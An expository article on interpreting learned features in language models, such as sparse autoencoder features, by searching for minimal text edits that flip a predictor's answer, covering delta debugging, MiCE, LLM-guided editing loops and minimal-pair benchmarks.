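# Finding what a learned feature detects by making small text edits until a prediction flips

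## Background: learned features, predictors and minimal pairs

A learned feature is a quantity inside a trained machine-learning model that responds to some inputs and not to others. In a language model, one feature might respond to French text and another to mentions of weapons. These features form during training without engineers specifying them, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one detects. One way is to take a text the feature responds to, change a word or two, and see whether the response goes away. If it does, the edit is a clue to what the feature detects.

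The same procedure works on any predictor, which is a function that takes a text and returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. Examples include a spam filter and a check for whether a feature is active. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting pairs of texts show what a feature means or only which surface cues, such as a particular word or punctuation mark, activate it.

### How a sparse autoencoder computes an activation

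A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers that also depends on the tokens that came before. The simplest candidates for features are the individual positions in this list, called neurons, but many neurons respond in unrelated contexts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises the usual hypothesis, called superposition, that the model stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so each feature is a direction spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap.

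A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo this overlap. Training teaches it to rewrite the model's vector as a sum of a few active features out of a very large stock. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million learned features for Google's Gemma 2 models. They define an SAE with two equations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

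Here x is the model's vector for one token. The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights and adds an offset, which gives one number per feature, and the function σ then sets most of those numbers to zero. Each number that remains is an activation: it measures how strongly that feature responds to that token. The second equation is the decoder. Every feature has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its activation, to get x̂, an approximation of the original x. Training pushes down the sum of two quantities:

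$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the features with a nonzero activation, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and each feature would probably mean little on its own.

In the Gemma Scope SAEs, σ is a function called JumpReLU. Each feature i has its own learned threshold θᵢ, and the function leaves a value z unchanged if it is above θᵢ and replaces it with zero otherwise. With a threshold of 2, for example, a value of 1.9 gives an activation of 0, while 2.1 gives 2.1. The activation is never between 0 and 2, so a very small change in the input can move it from 0 to just above 2.

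### From a number to a yes-or-no answer

That jump makes it easy to turn a feature into a yes-or-no predictor. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) counts a feature as firing whenever its activation is above zero. A researcher who cares only about strong responses can set a higher cutoff.

The feature has an activation on each token of a text, so the predictor also needs a rule for the text as a whole. Karne looks only at the final token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) use one test for whole passages and another for marked tokens within them. The choice matters because an edit can switch the feature off at the last token and leave it on in the middle.

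Once the rule is fixed, every possible text falls into one of two groups, and the line between them is the predictor's decision boundary. A flip is a change of answer after an edit. The word "line" comes from geometry and fits text poorly, since no sentence lies halfway between one that mentions a cat and one that mentions a dog. For this reason, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a decision boundary as the partition itself, meaning all texts together with their labels. The local decision boundary around a text x is the set of texts within some distance ε of x, together with their labels. The distance could be the number of changed words or an expert's judgment of what counts as a small change.

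### Why the strongest examples leave a feature's meaning open

The standard way to interpret a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, without editing them. A second language model now usually does this step. Paulo and colleagues show the model 40 passages of 32 tokens each and ask for a short description, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features.

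This approach can mislead because texts from the same source share many properties. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem with neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that activated the neuron most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these three collections would have been confident in an answer that was probably wrong. Across four collections, the neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of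 top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random.

SAE features tend to look cleaner than neurons, but a feature that looks clean can still fail to fire on texts similar to its activating examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write such texts and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The new texts do not seem to be at fault. Human judges who did not know which texts were which saw 62 of the texts on which a feature had failed to fire, and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable" from the activating examples, close to the 83% for real activating examples. So for a minority of features, the condition for firing is narrower than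 the pattern a careful reader sees.

Karne found a similar gap between languages. Features described in terms of a topic or meaning failed to fire up to four times as often when the same content was in Serbian as when it was reworded in English. Karne treats the sizes of these gaps as upper bounds because the study selected features that fired on English and Russian versions of a sentence.

Looking at weaker activations as well partly fixes this. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose highest activations fall almost entirely on words for bombs and nuclear weapons, while weaker ones fall on "troops", "threat" and "states". The wider sample shows that the feature is not limited to weapons, but does not make clear what it detects. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that descriptions based only on the top examples were specific but missed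 much of the range, while descriptions based on evenly spread examples could become too broad to be useful. Adding examples of low activation also helps. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports a substantial gain from doing this for features of image models, but also that these examples cannot directly separate properties that occur together.

If two features always occur together in the training data, no amount of training on reconstruction will reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. More generally, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that strongly activating examples show what correlates with a feature's response, which may differ from what causes it. To find the cause, someone has to write a text that contains some of the correlated properties without the others.

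### Minimal pairs

Linguists have long had a tool for this. A minimal pair consists of two expressions that differ in one small respect. The English words "let" and "lit" differ only in their vowel and mean different things, so English must treat the two vowels as distinct sounds. The method works for grammar as well:

- The cats annoy Tim.
- The cats annoys Tim.

The first sentence is acceptable and the second is not, and only the verb's ending can explain the difference. This pair comes from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which tests language models on 67,000 such pairs by checking whether a model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

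A minimal pair isolates one property only if its two sentences match in everything else. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model may well assign the second a higher probability, although it is ungrammatical, because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about anyone named Cordelia. The sentences differ in subject as well as grammaticality, so comparing their probabilities doesn't isolate grammar. Hu and colleagues therefore require that both sentences plausibly express the same message and differ by exactly one error.

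This is hard to arrange, especially for a program. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built pairs in 33 languages with automatic edits, such as deleting the negation from "She does not drink milk anymore". When people checked a sample, they judged that the pair lacked the intended contrast 9.6% of the time overall and 30% of the time for English. Two thirds of the sample were pairs on which models had the strongest preferences, so the rate for the whole collection may differ. The researchers corrected or discarded the faulty pairs.

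The same idea applies to a feature. A feature that fires on "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" could be detecting a question, a title in quotation marks, a musician's name, or the word "song". One way to test the last possibility is to replace "song" with "painting" and run the new sentence through the model. The word mattered, at least in this sentence, if the feature stops firing, and was unnecessary here if it still fires. A boundary search automates this by editing a text step by step until it finds a minimal pair with one member on each side of the decision boundary.

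### Counterfactual edits, adversarial edits and contrast sets

Two research traditions had already been looking for small edits that flip a prediction, with opposite purposes. People who want to explain automated decisions look for counterfactuals, such as the change that would have got a loan approved. People who study the security of classifiers look for adversarial examples, inputs that trick a model into a mistake. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, observes that both can come out of the same optimisation problem:

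$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{des})$$

The formula describes a search for an input x′ that is close to the original x and for which the predictor f gives an answer close to the desired one, y_des. The number λ sets how much the answer matters relative to closeness. Freiesleben's main distinction between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is whether the new answer is correct, which is not part of the formula. Suppose a bank's software rejects an applicant but would have accepted her with €5,000 more in yearly salary and one loan fewer. That changed application is a counterfactual. If the software also accepts her when she falsely claims to own two pets, that application is an adversarial example, since nothing about her has changed. Freiesleben also says that a counterfactual should be the nearest input that gets the other answer, while an adversarial example need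 not be.

Whether a text edit is counterfactual or adversarial depends on whether the true label should change. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary classifier of film reviews and the phrase "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". Changing the phrase to "the year's worst and most predictable comedy" is a counterfactual edit, because any reader would now call the review negative. Changing it to "the best and most unpredictable comedy this year" keeps the praise, but if the classifier's probability of a positive review drops from 0.91 to 0.13, the edit is adversarial.

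Contrast sets look much like collections of counterfactual edits, and people often confuse the two, but they are made differently. For contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues asked experts to alter test items by hand, without consulting a model, in small ways that typically change the correct answer. In one item, an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. Crowd workers did something similar with film reviews for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), for example changing "not all of the story makes full sense" to "some of the story makes sense".

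Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the process because edits chosen by looking at a model's answers tend to reflect that model's quirks. Madsen and colleagues note that pairs made without a model do not by themselves explain any model. They are still a demanding test of models, whose performance fell by up to 25% on some of the ten contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues built. A failure shows that the model's boundary is in the wrong place near that item. Because nobody can label every neighbouring text, the boundary may still be wrong near an item that the model passes.

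Readers can say whether a film review is positive, but a learned feature comes with no correct answers, only someone's hypothesis about what it detects. Whether an edit is adversarial therefore depends on the hypothesis. Suppose a feature fires on "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" but not on "the best and most unpredictable comedy this year". Someone who thinks the feature detects praise would call the edit adversarial, because the praise hasn't changed, while someone who thinks it detects the words "the year's" would call it an ordinary counterfactual to which the feature responded correctly.

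### What it is that flips

"The prediction flipped" can refer to three different things:

- **The feature's own activation** crosses its threshold.
- **The target model's output** changes. The target model is the real model that researchers want to understand.
- **A surrogate predictor's answer** changes. A surrogate is a cheaper or simpler stand-in that someone has built to give the same answers as the target model.

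Evidence about one of these is not automatically evidence about another. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's encoder weights, which determine when it fires, from its decoder weights, which determine what it then adds to the model's computation. The texts that activate a feature need not match its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. An edit could switch off a feature without changing the output if other features have the same effect, or it could change the output without acting through the feature.

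Connecting a feature to the model's output requires an intervention inside the model. Liu and Deng set a feature's activation to zero and measure how the output changes. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses minimal pairs such as "The author near the senators", which a model should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which it should continue with "are". The change in verb does not show where the model represents singular and plural, so *CausalGym* takes part of the internal representation from one sentence, inserts it while the model processes the other, and checks whether the predicted verb changes to match the first sentence.

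A surrogate is one step further removed. Paulo and colleagues score a written description of a feature by giving it to another language model, which uses it to guess which passages activate the feature. That second model, with the description, is a surrogate for the feature. An edit that flips its guess shows how it applies the description to the two texts, but the feature's activation may not have changed. On Karne's Serbian sentences, for example, the description implies that the feature will fire, but often it does not. The only way to tell whether the feature flips too is to run both texts through the target model.

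## How a search finds the smallest edit that flips a prediction

A boundary search takes a text and a predictor and looks for the nearest text that gets a different answer. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, state the problem as a minimisation with a condition attached. For a yes-or-no predictor it reads:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

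Here x is the original text, x′ is the edited text, f is the predictor and d measures the distance between the two texts. Freiesleben's formula in the previous section allowed a trade-off between closeness and reaching the new answer. This one requires the flip, so a tiny edit that leaves the answer unchanged isn't a solution.

Researchers judge an edit on validity and minimality. Validity is whether the prediction actually changes when the predictor is run on the edited text, and minimality is how close the edit is to the smallest one that would change the prediction. Replacing the entire text is an easy way to get a valid edit, but it shows almost nothing about what the predictor responds to.

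The usual choice for d is word-level edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of words you must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other. "The cats annoy Tim" is at distance 1 from both "The cats annoyed Tim" and "The cats really annoy Tim". Dividing by the number of words in the original makes long and short texts comparable, so both of these edits have size 0.25. The measure doesn't account for meaning, so replacing "good" with "great" counts the same as replacing it with "terrible", and a faithful paraphrase can be very far from the original.

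### Why exact search is infeasible

In principle, a program could be guaranteed to find the smallest edit by trying every one-word edit, then every two-word edit, and so on until the prediction flips, but the number of candidates grows too fast. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an eight-word sentence has about 400,000 variants with one word substituted, 70 billion with two and 7 quadrillion with three. Insertions and deletions add more. Trying every one-word substitution in a short sentence is feasible, but trying every two-word substitution usually isn't.

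How much a cleverer algorithm can shorten the search depends on the type of model, as Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They studied predictors whose input is a list of zeros and ones, and asked whether changing at most k of them can change the prediction. This is easy to answer for a linear model, which adds up a weighted score, because each change moves the score by a fixed amount. One can rank the changes and make the most helpful ones first. The question is also easy for decision trees. In a neural network with several layers, the effect of one change depends on the others, and the problem is NP-complete. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The result concerns the worst case, so the smallest edit to a particular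 text may still be easy to find.

### Locally minimal edits

Practical searches therefore aim for something weaker. An edit is locally minimal if undoing any single change in it also undoes the flip.

The idea comes from software debugging. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) consider a program that works until someone makes several changes, and ask which of them cause the failure. For a boundary search, the changes are word edits and the "failure" is the flip. Cleve and Zeller call a set of changes minimal if no smaller part of it causes the failure. Establishing this by testing alone can take 2ⁿ − 1 tests for n changes, which is over a million tests for 20 changes. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves a similar limit for neural networks. Unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no fast algorithm can always find a set of input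 changes with no superfluous part. Local minimality, which Cleve and Zeller call 1-minimality, takes only n tests to check, one for each change.

A locally minimal edit can still be larger than necessary. Suppose a predictor correctly identifies whether someone liked a film, and the original text is "I think the film was good". The sentence "I do not think the film was not bad" makes three changes and expresses a negative opinion. Undoing any one of them makes the opinion positive again, so the edit is locally minimal. But "I think the film was bad" flips the prediction with only one change.

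Cleve and Zeller's algorithm, delta debugging, reduces a large set of changes to a locally minimal one:

1. Split the changes into two halves and test each half alone. If one half is enough to cause the flip, discard the other and start again.
2. If neither half is enough, split the changes into smaller groups. Test each group alone, and then test everything except that group. Whenever a smaller set still causes the flip, continue with that set.
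3. Stop when each group is a single change and removing any of them undoes the flip.

For n changes, this takes about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst, or 460 tests for 20 changes. In one of Cleve and Zeller's trials, a sequence of 95 user actions crashed the Mozilla browser, and the algorithm took 39 tests to reduce it to three. It also reduced the web page from 896 lines to one. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies the method to language models to cut down the worked examples in a prompt.

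Some changes only make sense together. When Cleve and Zeller searched 8,721 changes to a debugger, most combinations gave no usable result because the changes depended on each other. Grouping related changes reduced the number of tests from 470 to 97. Text edits have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an edit turns "The cats annoy Tim" into "The cat annoys Tim", undoing only one of the two changes leaves an ungrammatical sentence. A predictor will still return an answer, but the bad grammar may have affected it. It is probably better to treat the two changes as one.

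### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know what a feature detects. A text's score is the feature's highest activation on any token in the text, and the feature counts as firing if the score is at least 1.0. "I am sorry that the parcel arrived late" scores 6.0.

The researcher asks a language model for a small edit that might switch the feature off. The model outputs "I am glad that the parcel arrived early", which scores 0.1. The prediction has flipped, but two words have changed, so the researcher next undoes each change separately.

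| Text | Score | Fires? |
|---|---|---|
| I am sorry that the parcel arrived late | 6.0 | Yes |
| I am glad that the parcel arrived early | 0.1 | No |
| I am sorry that the parcel arrived early | 5.8 | Yes |
| I am glad that the parcel arrived late | 0.2 | No |

Restoring "late" leaves the feature off, but restoring "sorry" makes it fire again, so only the change from "sorry" to "glad" is necessary. The search ends with two sentences that differ in one word. No flipping edit can be smaller, although other one-word edits might also work. The final sentence is a little odd, since people are rarely glad that a parcel is late. The language model probably changed both words to keep the sentence sensible, and restoring "late" made the sentence less natural but isolated the word that mattered.

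The obvious reading of this pair is that the feature detects apologies. But replacing "sorry" with "glad" removes both the apology and the word "sorry", so the pair can't distinguish between the two. To do that, the researcher needs texts that have one without the other:

| Text | If it detects apologies | If it detects the word "sorry" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am sorry that the parcel arrived late | Fires | Fires | 6.0 |
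| I am glad that the parcel arrived late | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | 0.2 |
| We apologise for the late delivery | Fires | Doesn't fire | 0.4 |
| The road is in a sorry state | Doesn't fire | Fires | 5.1 |

All four results are consistent with the feature detecting the word, but only two are consistent with it detecting the apology. The last two texts are many edits away from the original, so a search for the nearest flip would not have produced them. Someone had to choose them because the two explanations imply different results for them. Other explanations are still possible. For example, the feature might also fire on "pitiful", which nobody has tried.

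### Deleting and substituting words

Delta debugging can shrink an edit that flips the prediction, but the search has to find such an edit first. The simplest approach is to delete or replace words and measure the result each time. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Neuron to Graph* for all 18,432 neurons in the six layers of a small language model. For each neuron, they started with ten of the texts that activated it most strongly.

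The program first finds the token with the highest activation and removes everything else. It then restores the preceding tokens one at a time, moving backwards, until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text. This gives the shortest preceding context that keeps half of the activation. Without the last token restored, the activation would be below half, so the contexts with and without that token are a minimal pair for whether the neuron keeps at least half its activation.

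Next, the program replaces each remaining token with a blank and calculates how much this matters:

$$\text{importance} = 1 - \frac{\text{activation with the token blanked out}}{\text{activation before}}$$

An importance of 0 means the token makes no difference, and 1 means the neuron switches off without it. A small language model, DistilBERT, then generates substitutes for the important tokens. The program runs each new version through the target model and keeps it if the activation is at least half of the previous value. It discards the rest, although these are the versions on the other side of the boundary.

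Finally, the program combines what is left into a graph of token sequences, with wildcards where any token will do. One such graph describes a neuron that fires on "except" when one of a small set of words comes before it. The graph predicts that the neuron will fire wherever a new text matches one of the sequences. For the invented feature above, the graph would probably contain little more than the word "sorry".

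Foote and colleagues tested each graph on ten further texts. They measured precision, the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall, the share of real firings that the graph predicted. They compared the graphs with two simple lookup tables. One stores the tokens that activated the neuron, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
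|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Token alone | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Token and five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The graphs strike a better balance than either table, but most of the firings they predict in the last layer are wrong. Foote and colleagues explain that neurons in later layers tend to respond to more abstract properties, which many different words can express, while a graph can only match exact tokens. For example, one neuron seemed to fire on any repeated sequence of tokens, but its graph was a collection of apparently unrelated words, and the researchers had to work out what the words had in common.

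The test texts also came from the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. A shorter version of the work, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), notes that this leaves out weaker activations, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the graphs would do on ordinary text.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adapted the method to SAE features, mainly because it can measure precision with little compute. An explanation can be much too broad and still score well. For a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", an earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every "stop". The graphs did well on some features and badly on others, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one feature, and 0.06 and 0.05 for another. The researchers concluded that the method captures only very simple patterns.

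Descriptions written by language models, like those of Paulo and colleagues, have since largely replaced these graphs. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector of AI-generated text from SAE features and discards those whose descriptions poorly predict their activations. Unlike a graph of tokens, a description can mention an abstract property such as an apology. But it is harder to check, because applying it to a new text takes another language model.

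### Training an editor to flip the answer

Replacing one word at a time works poorly when several words have to change together. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) addressed this in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* by training a second model to make the edits. They designed their method, usually written MiCE, for text classifiers, such as those that label film reviews positive or negative.

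The first stage trains the editor. For each review in the training data, the program finds the words that most influence the classifier by using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each word's vector would change the output. It hides between 20% and 55% of the words, puts the review's label in front, and trains a language model called T5 to fill the gaps. T5 therefore learns what kinds of words belong in positive and negative reviews.

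In the second stage, MiCE hides the influential words in a new review and puts the opposite label in front, so T5 fills the gaps with words that suit that label. Hiding too little may leave the prediction unchanged, and hiding too much makes the edit needlessly large. MiCE therefore uses a binary search to choose how much of the text to hide, between 0% and 55%. If an amount produces a flip, it tries a smaller one, and if not, it tries a larger one. It tries four amounts and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps for each. If none of them flips the prediction, it edits the three most promising texts again, for up to three rounds.

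Ross and colleagues tested this on three datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Flip rate | Average share of words edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroups | Which of six topics a post is about | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| RACE | The answer to a multiple-choice reading question | 91.5% | 33.1% |

Giving T5 extra training and hiding influential words both made the edits smaller. On IMDB, the average share of the text changed rose to 25.7% when the program hid random words instead, and to 36.0% when it used T5 without the extra training.

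These edits are reliable but not very small. The average review had about 230 tokens, so 17.3% is roughly 40 of them, compared with the single word in the "sorry" example. People don't necessarily do much better. On 76 reviews from Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, human edits changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%. MiCE altered only about 30% of the words that the human editors had altered. Evidently, several quite different small edits can flip the prediction for the same text, and a search that returns one of them doesn't reveal the others.

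Some of the smallest edits revealed the most about the classifier. In a favourable review that ended with "7/10", MiCE changed the rating to "4/10" and left the praise unchanged, which flipped the prediction to negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of the words. In these edits, ratings were among the words that MiCE inserted and removed most disproportionately, which suggests that the classifier often relied on the number and made little use of the rest of the review.

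Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not strictly minimal, because part of an edit might be enough to flip the answer. Delta debugging could check this but would require more tests. Searching for smaller edits also involves a tradeoff. When *CREST* (2023) switched off MiCE's search for the smallest amount of text to hide, the edits flipped the answer more often, but they were less fluent and further from the original.

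The larger obstacle to using MiCE on learned features is how much computation it takes. One edit to a film review took about 15 seconds, and the editor needs training for each new predictor. That is reasonable for one classifier, but an SAE can have many thousands of features, and each would need its own editor.

### Letting a language model propose the edits

General-purpose language models can edit text without special training, so they are now used as the editor. The earliest methods asked a model for an edit and accepted the result. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) introduced one such method, FIZLE, and reported a clear trade-off, in which edits further from the original were more likely to flip the prediction.

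McAleese and Keane compared older methods with FIZLE, which used GPT-4 Turbo to write the edits. FIZLE's edits flipped a classifier's answer 88% of the time on sentences from film reviews, and 42% of the time on a task about whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. An older method called CLOSS, which uses gradients to choose among plausible substitute words, flipped 96% and 99% of answers on the same two tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's edits read more naturally, but it had no access to the classifier and received no feedback when an edit failed.

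*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) searches for an edit in a loop. A language model proposes an edit, the predictor evaluates the edited text, and the search stops if the prediction has flipped. Otherwise, the language model revises its failed attempt using feedback such as the predictor's confidence or a list of influential words.

This made a large difference on news articles, where the predictor had to choose one of four topics. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, the flip rate rose from 42% for FIZLE to 90% for iFlip with written feedback. The edits also became larger, as their average similarity to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.53 (1 means identical). On a harder task, where the editor had to change whether one sentence follows from another by rewriting the first, the flip rate rose only from 40% to 57%. Today's models are stronger than those tested and would probably need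 fewer attempts.

The content of the feedback seems to matter less than the chance to try again. With a smaller editor, OLMo 2 7B, FIZLE flipped 31% of the news articles, while the loop flipped 74% when the only feedback was that the attempt had failed. Adding the predictor's confidence to the feedback raised this to 78%, and pointing the editor to randomly chosen words raised it to 79%. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and on one of them confidence helped more than random words.

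Stopping at the first flip also mattered. When Wang and colleagues let the language model keep revising a successful edit, the prediction sometimes flipped back. A search for a minimal pair still has to make the edit smaller, but it can do this by undoing changes one at a time, as in the parcel example. If undoing a change reverses the flip, the program puts the change back.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses the same loop to test whether classifiers that judge the relation between two sentences rely on superficial patterns, such as the presence of a negation. GPT-4o removes one pattern with as few changes as possible while preserving the relation between the sentences. A short program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation is intact. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives an explanation and tries again. The researchers then measured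 how far the classifier's probability moved, without requiring a complete flip. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten suspected patterns and that RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six.

For a learned feature, the search uses the feature's own activation as the predictor. Measuring the other features that were active on the original text is also useful, because even a one-word edit can affect many of them. If dozens change along with the target, the pair of texts is weaker evidence about the target in particular.

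The editor is usually a different model from the one under study, although *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model edit texts to flip its own predictions. Agents that test explanations of features have more freedom than a fixed loop allows. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), they can submit up to 64 of their own texts at a time and see the activations. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) inserts candidate words into templates and revises its explanation based on the results.

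## The case that boundary pairs show what a feature means

A description of a feature, such as "fires on apologies", predicts which texts will activate it. A text that doesn't activate the feature rules out any description that predicts it would. Random texts seldom rule out a plausible description. The main argument for boundary pairs is that a non-activating text almost identical to an activating one often does, because most descriptions that fit the original also fit the edited version.

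EleutherAI, a research group that makes widely used software for interpreting features, uses a variant of the earlier "don't stop" example in which a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If one passage in a thousand contains "stop" in some other context, a random sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of including a passage that disproves the description "fires on every 'stop'". Changing one word, from "don't stop" to "please stop", disproves it because the feature no longer fires.

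A pair is also evidence about what causes the feature to activate. An activation depends only on the text and the model's fixed weights, so if two texts differ in one word and only one of the texts activates the feature, that word caused the difference in activation. A controlled experiment works the same way, with the researcher changing one factor and keeping the others constant.

Supporters of this view claim that a series of such comparisons, each chosen to separate the remaining explanations, leads to the property that makes the feature fire. One pair doesn't have to settle the matter, and in the parcel example it didn't. In this sense, the property that makes the feature fire is what the feature means.

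### Close negatives

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) applied this reasoning to the automatic descriptions of SAE features. These descriptions tend to be too broad and often miss that a feature responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore tested them on close negatives, sentences that resemble activating ones but don't activate the feature. Close negatives refuted descriptions more effectively and exposed biases in existing methods. The researchers also developed a procedure that improved descriptions by refining them over several rounds and splitting them into separate components.

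A close negative is a looser comparison than a minimal pair because two similar sentences can still differ in many words. It can show that a description is wrong without showing which word mattered.

Difficult negatives can also come from the SAE itself. EleutherAI suggested using texts that activate another feature with a nearly parallel decoder direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 of these texts per feature, alongside 50 random ones, and reports results for the two sets separately. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used counterexamples to challenge features that supposedly represent reasoning.

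### Word swaps that flip a sentiment label

A researcher who understands a feature correctly should be able to predict which edits will change the model's answer. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested this on BERT models that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced the classifier's last step, a weighted sum of hundreds of features, with a sparse version that relies on very few. With only its five most heavily weighted features, the sparse version was still 90.4% accurate, the same as with all its features. The original fell to 53.1%, little better than guessing.

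For each feature, the researchers made one word cloud of words that raise its activation and another of words that lower it. Their program took a sentence the classifier had labelled positive, picked an active feature at random, and replaced the word that activated it with a random word from the opposite cloud. "A marvel like none you've seen" became "A failure like none you've seen", and the positive sentiment score fell from 0.73 to 0.31. These swaps flipped the label 73.1% of the time with the sparse final step and 52.2% of the time with the original one.

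This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because any competent sentiment classifier should react when "marvel" becomes "failure", whatever its features represent. The difference between 73.1% and 52.2% also doesn't prove that the researchers understood the sparse version's features better, since a classifier that depends on few features is easier to flip by changing one of them.

Another of their experiments tested a less obvious prediction. It used a toxic-comment classifier trained not to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as toxic. The word clouds suggested that the model had overcorrected, since such words made up 43% of the clouds for features that count against toxicity. Wong and colleagues therefore added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments. The label flipped to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse final step and 62.2% with the original.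 Adding the word doesn't make a comment less toxic, so the flips are better evidence that the word clouds had captured something real about the features. The change in score could be small, however. In the paper's three examples, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52 and fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, just across the boundary at 0.5.

### Fifty pairs for each linguistic property

A single pair can't show whether a feature detects the word "sorry" or an apology, but many pairs might, if they all differ in the same property and use different words. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for 99 properties of English and 46 of Chinese, including the past tense, similes and politeness. For each property, they collected 50 sentences that have it and edited each to make a counterpart without it. The edit had to change only the smallest unit that carries the property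 and preserve the rest of the meaning. For example, one edit removes the passive voice by replacing "is eaten" with "eats".

The researchers ran all the pairs through Llama 3.1 8B and looked for SAE features that switch on and off with the property. They counted a feature as on if its activation was at least its median over the whole collection. For each feature they estimated two probabilities:

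- **The probability of sufficiency (PS)** is how often adding the property switches the feature on, among pairs where it is off without the property.
- **The probability of necessity (PN)** is how often removing the property switches the feature off, among pairs where it is on with the property.

Their first confidence index, feature representation confidence (FRC), is the harmonic mean of the two:

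$$FRC = \frac{2 \cdot PS \cdot PN}{PS + PN}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A feature with a PS of 0.9 and a PN of 0.5 gets 0.64, less than the ordinary average of 0.7.

The selected features scored well, with average FRC ranging from 0.75 for English morphology (the forms of words) to 0.82 for English syntax, and from 0.64 for Chinese morphology to 0.86 for Chinese syntax. These averages are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same pairs to choose the features and to score them.

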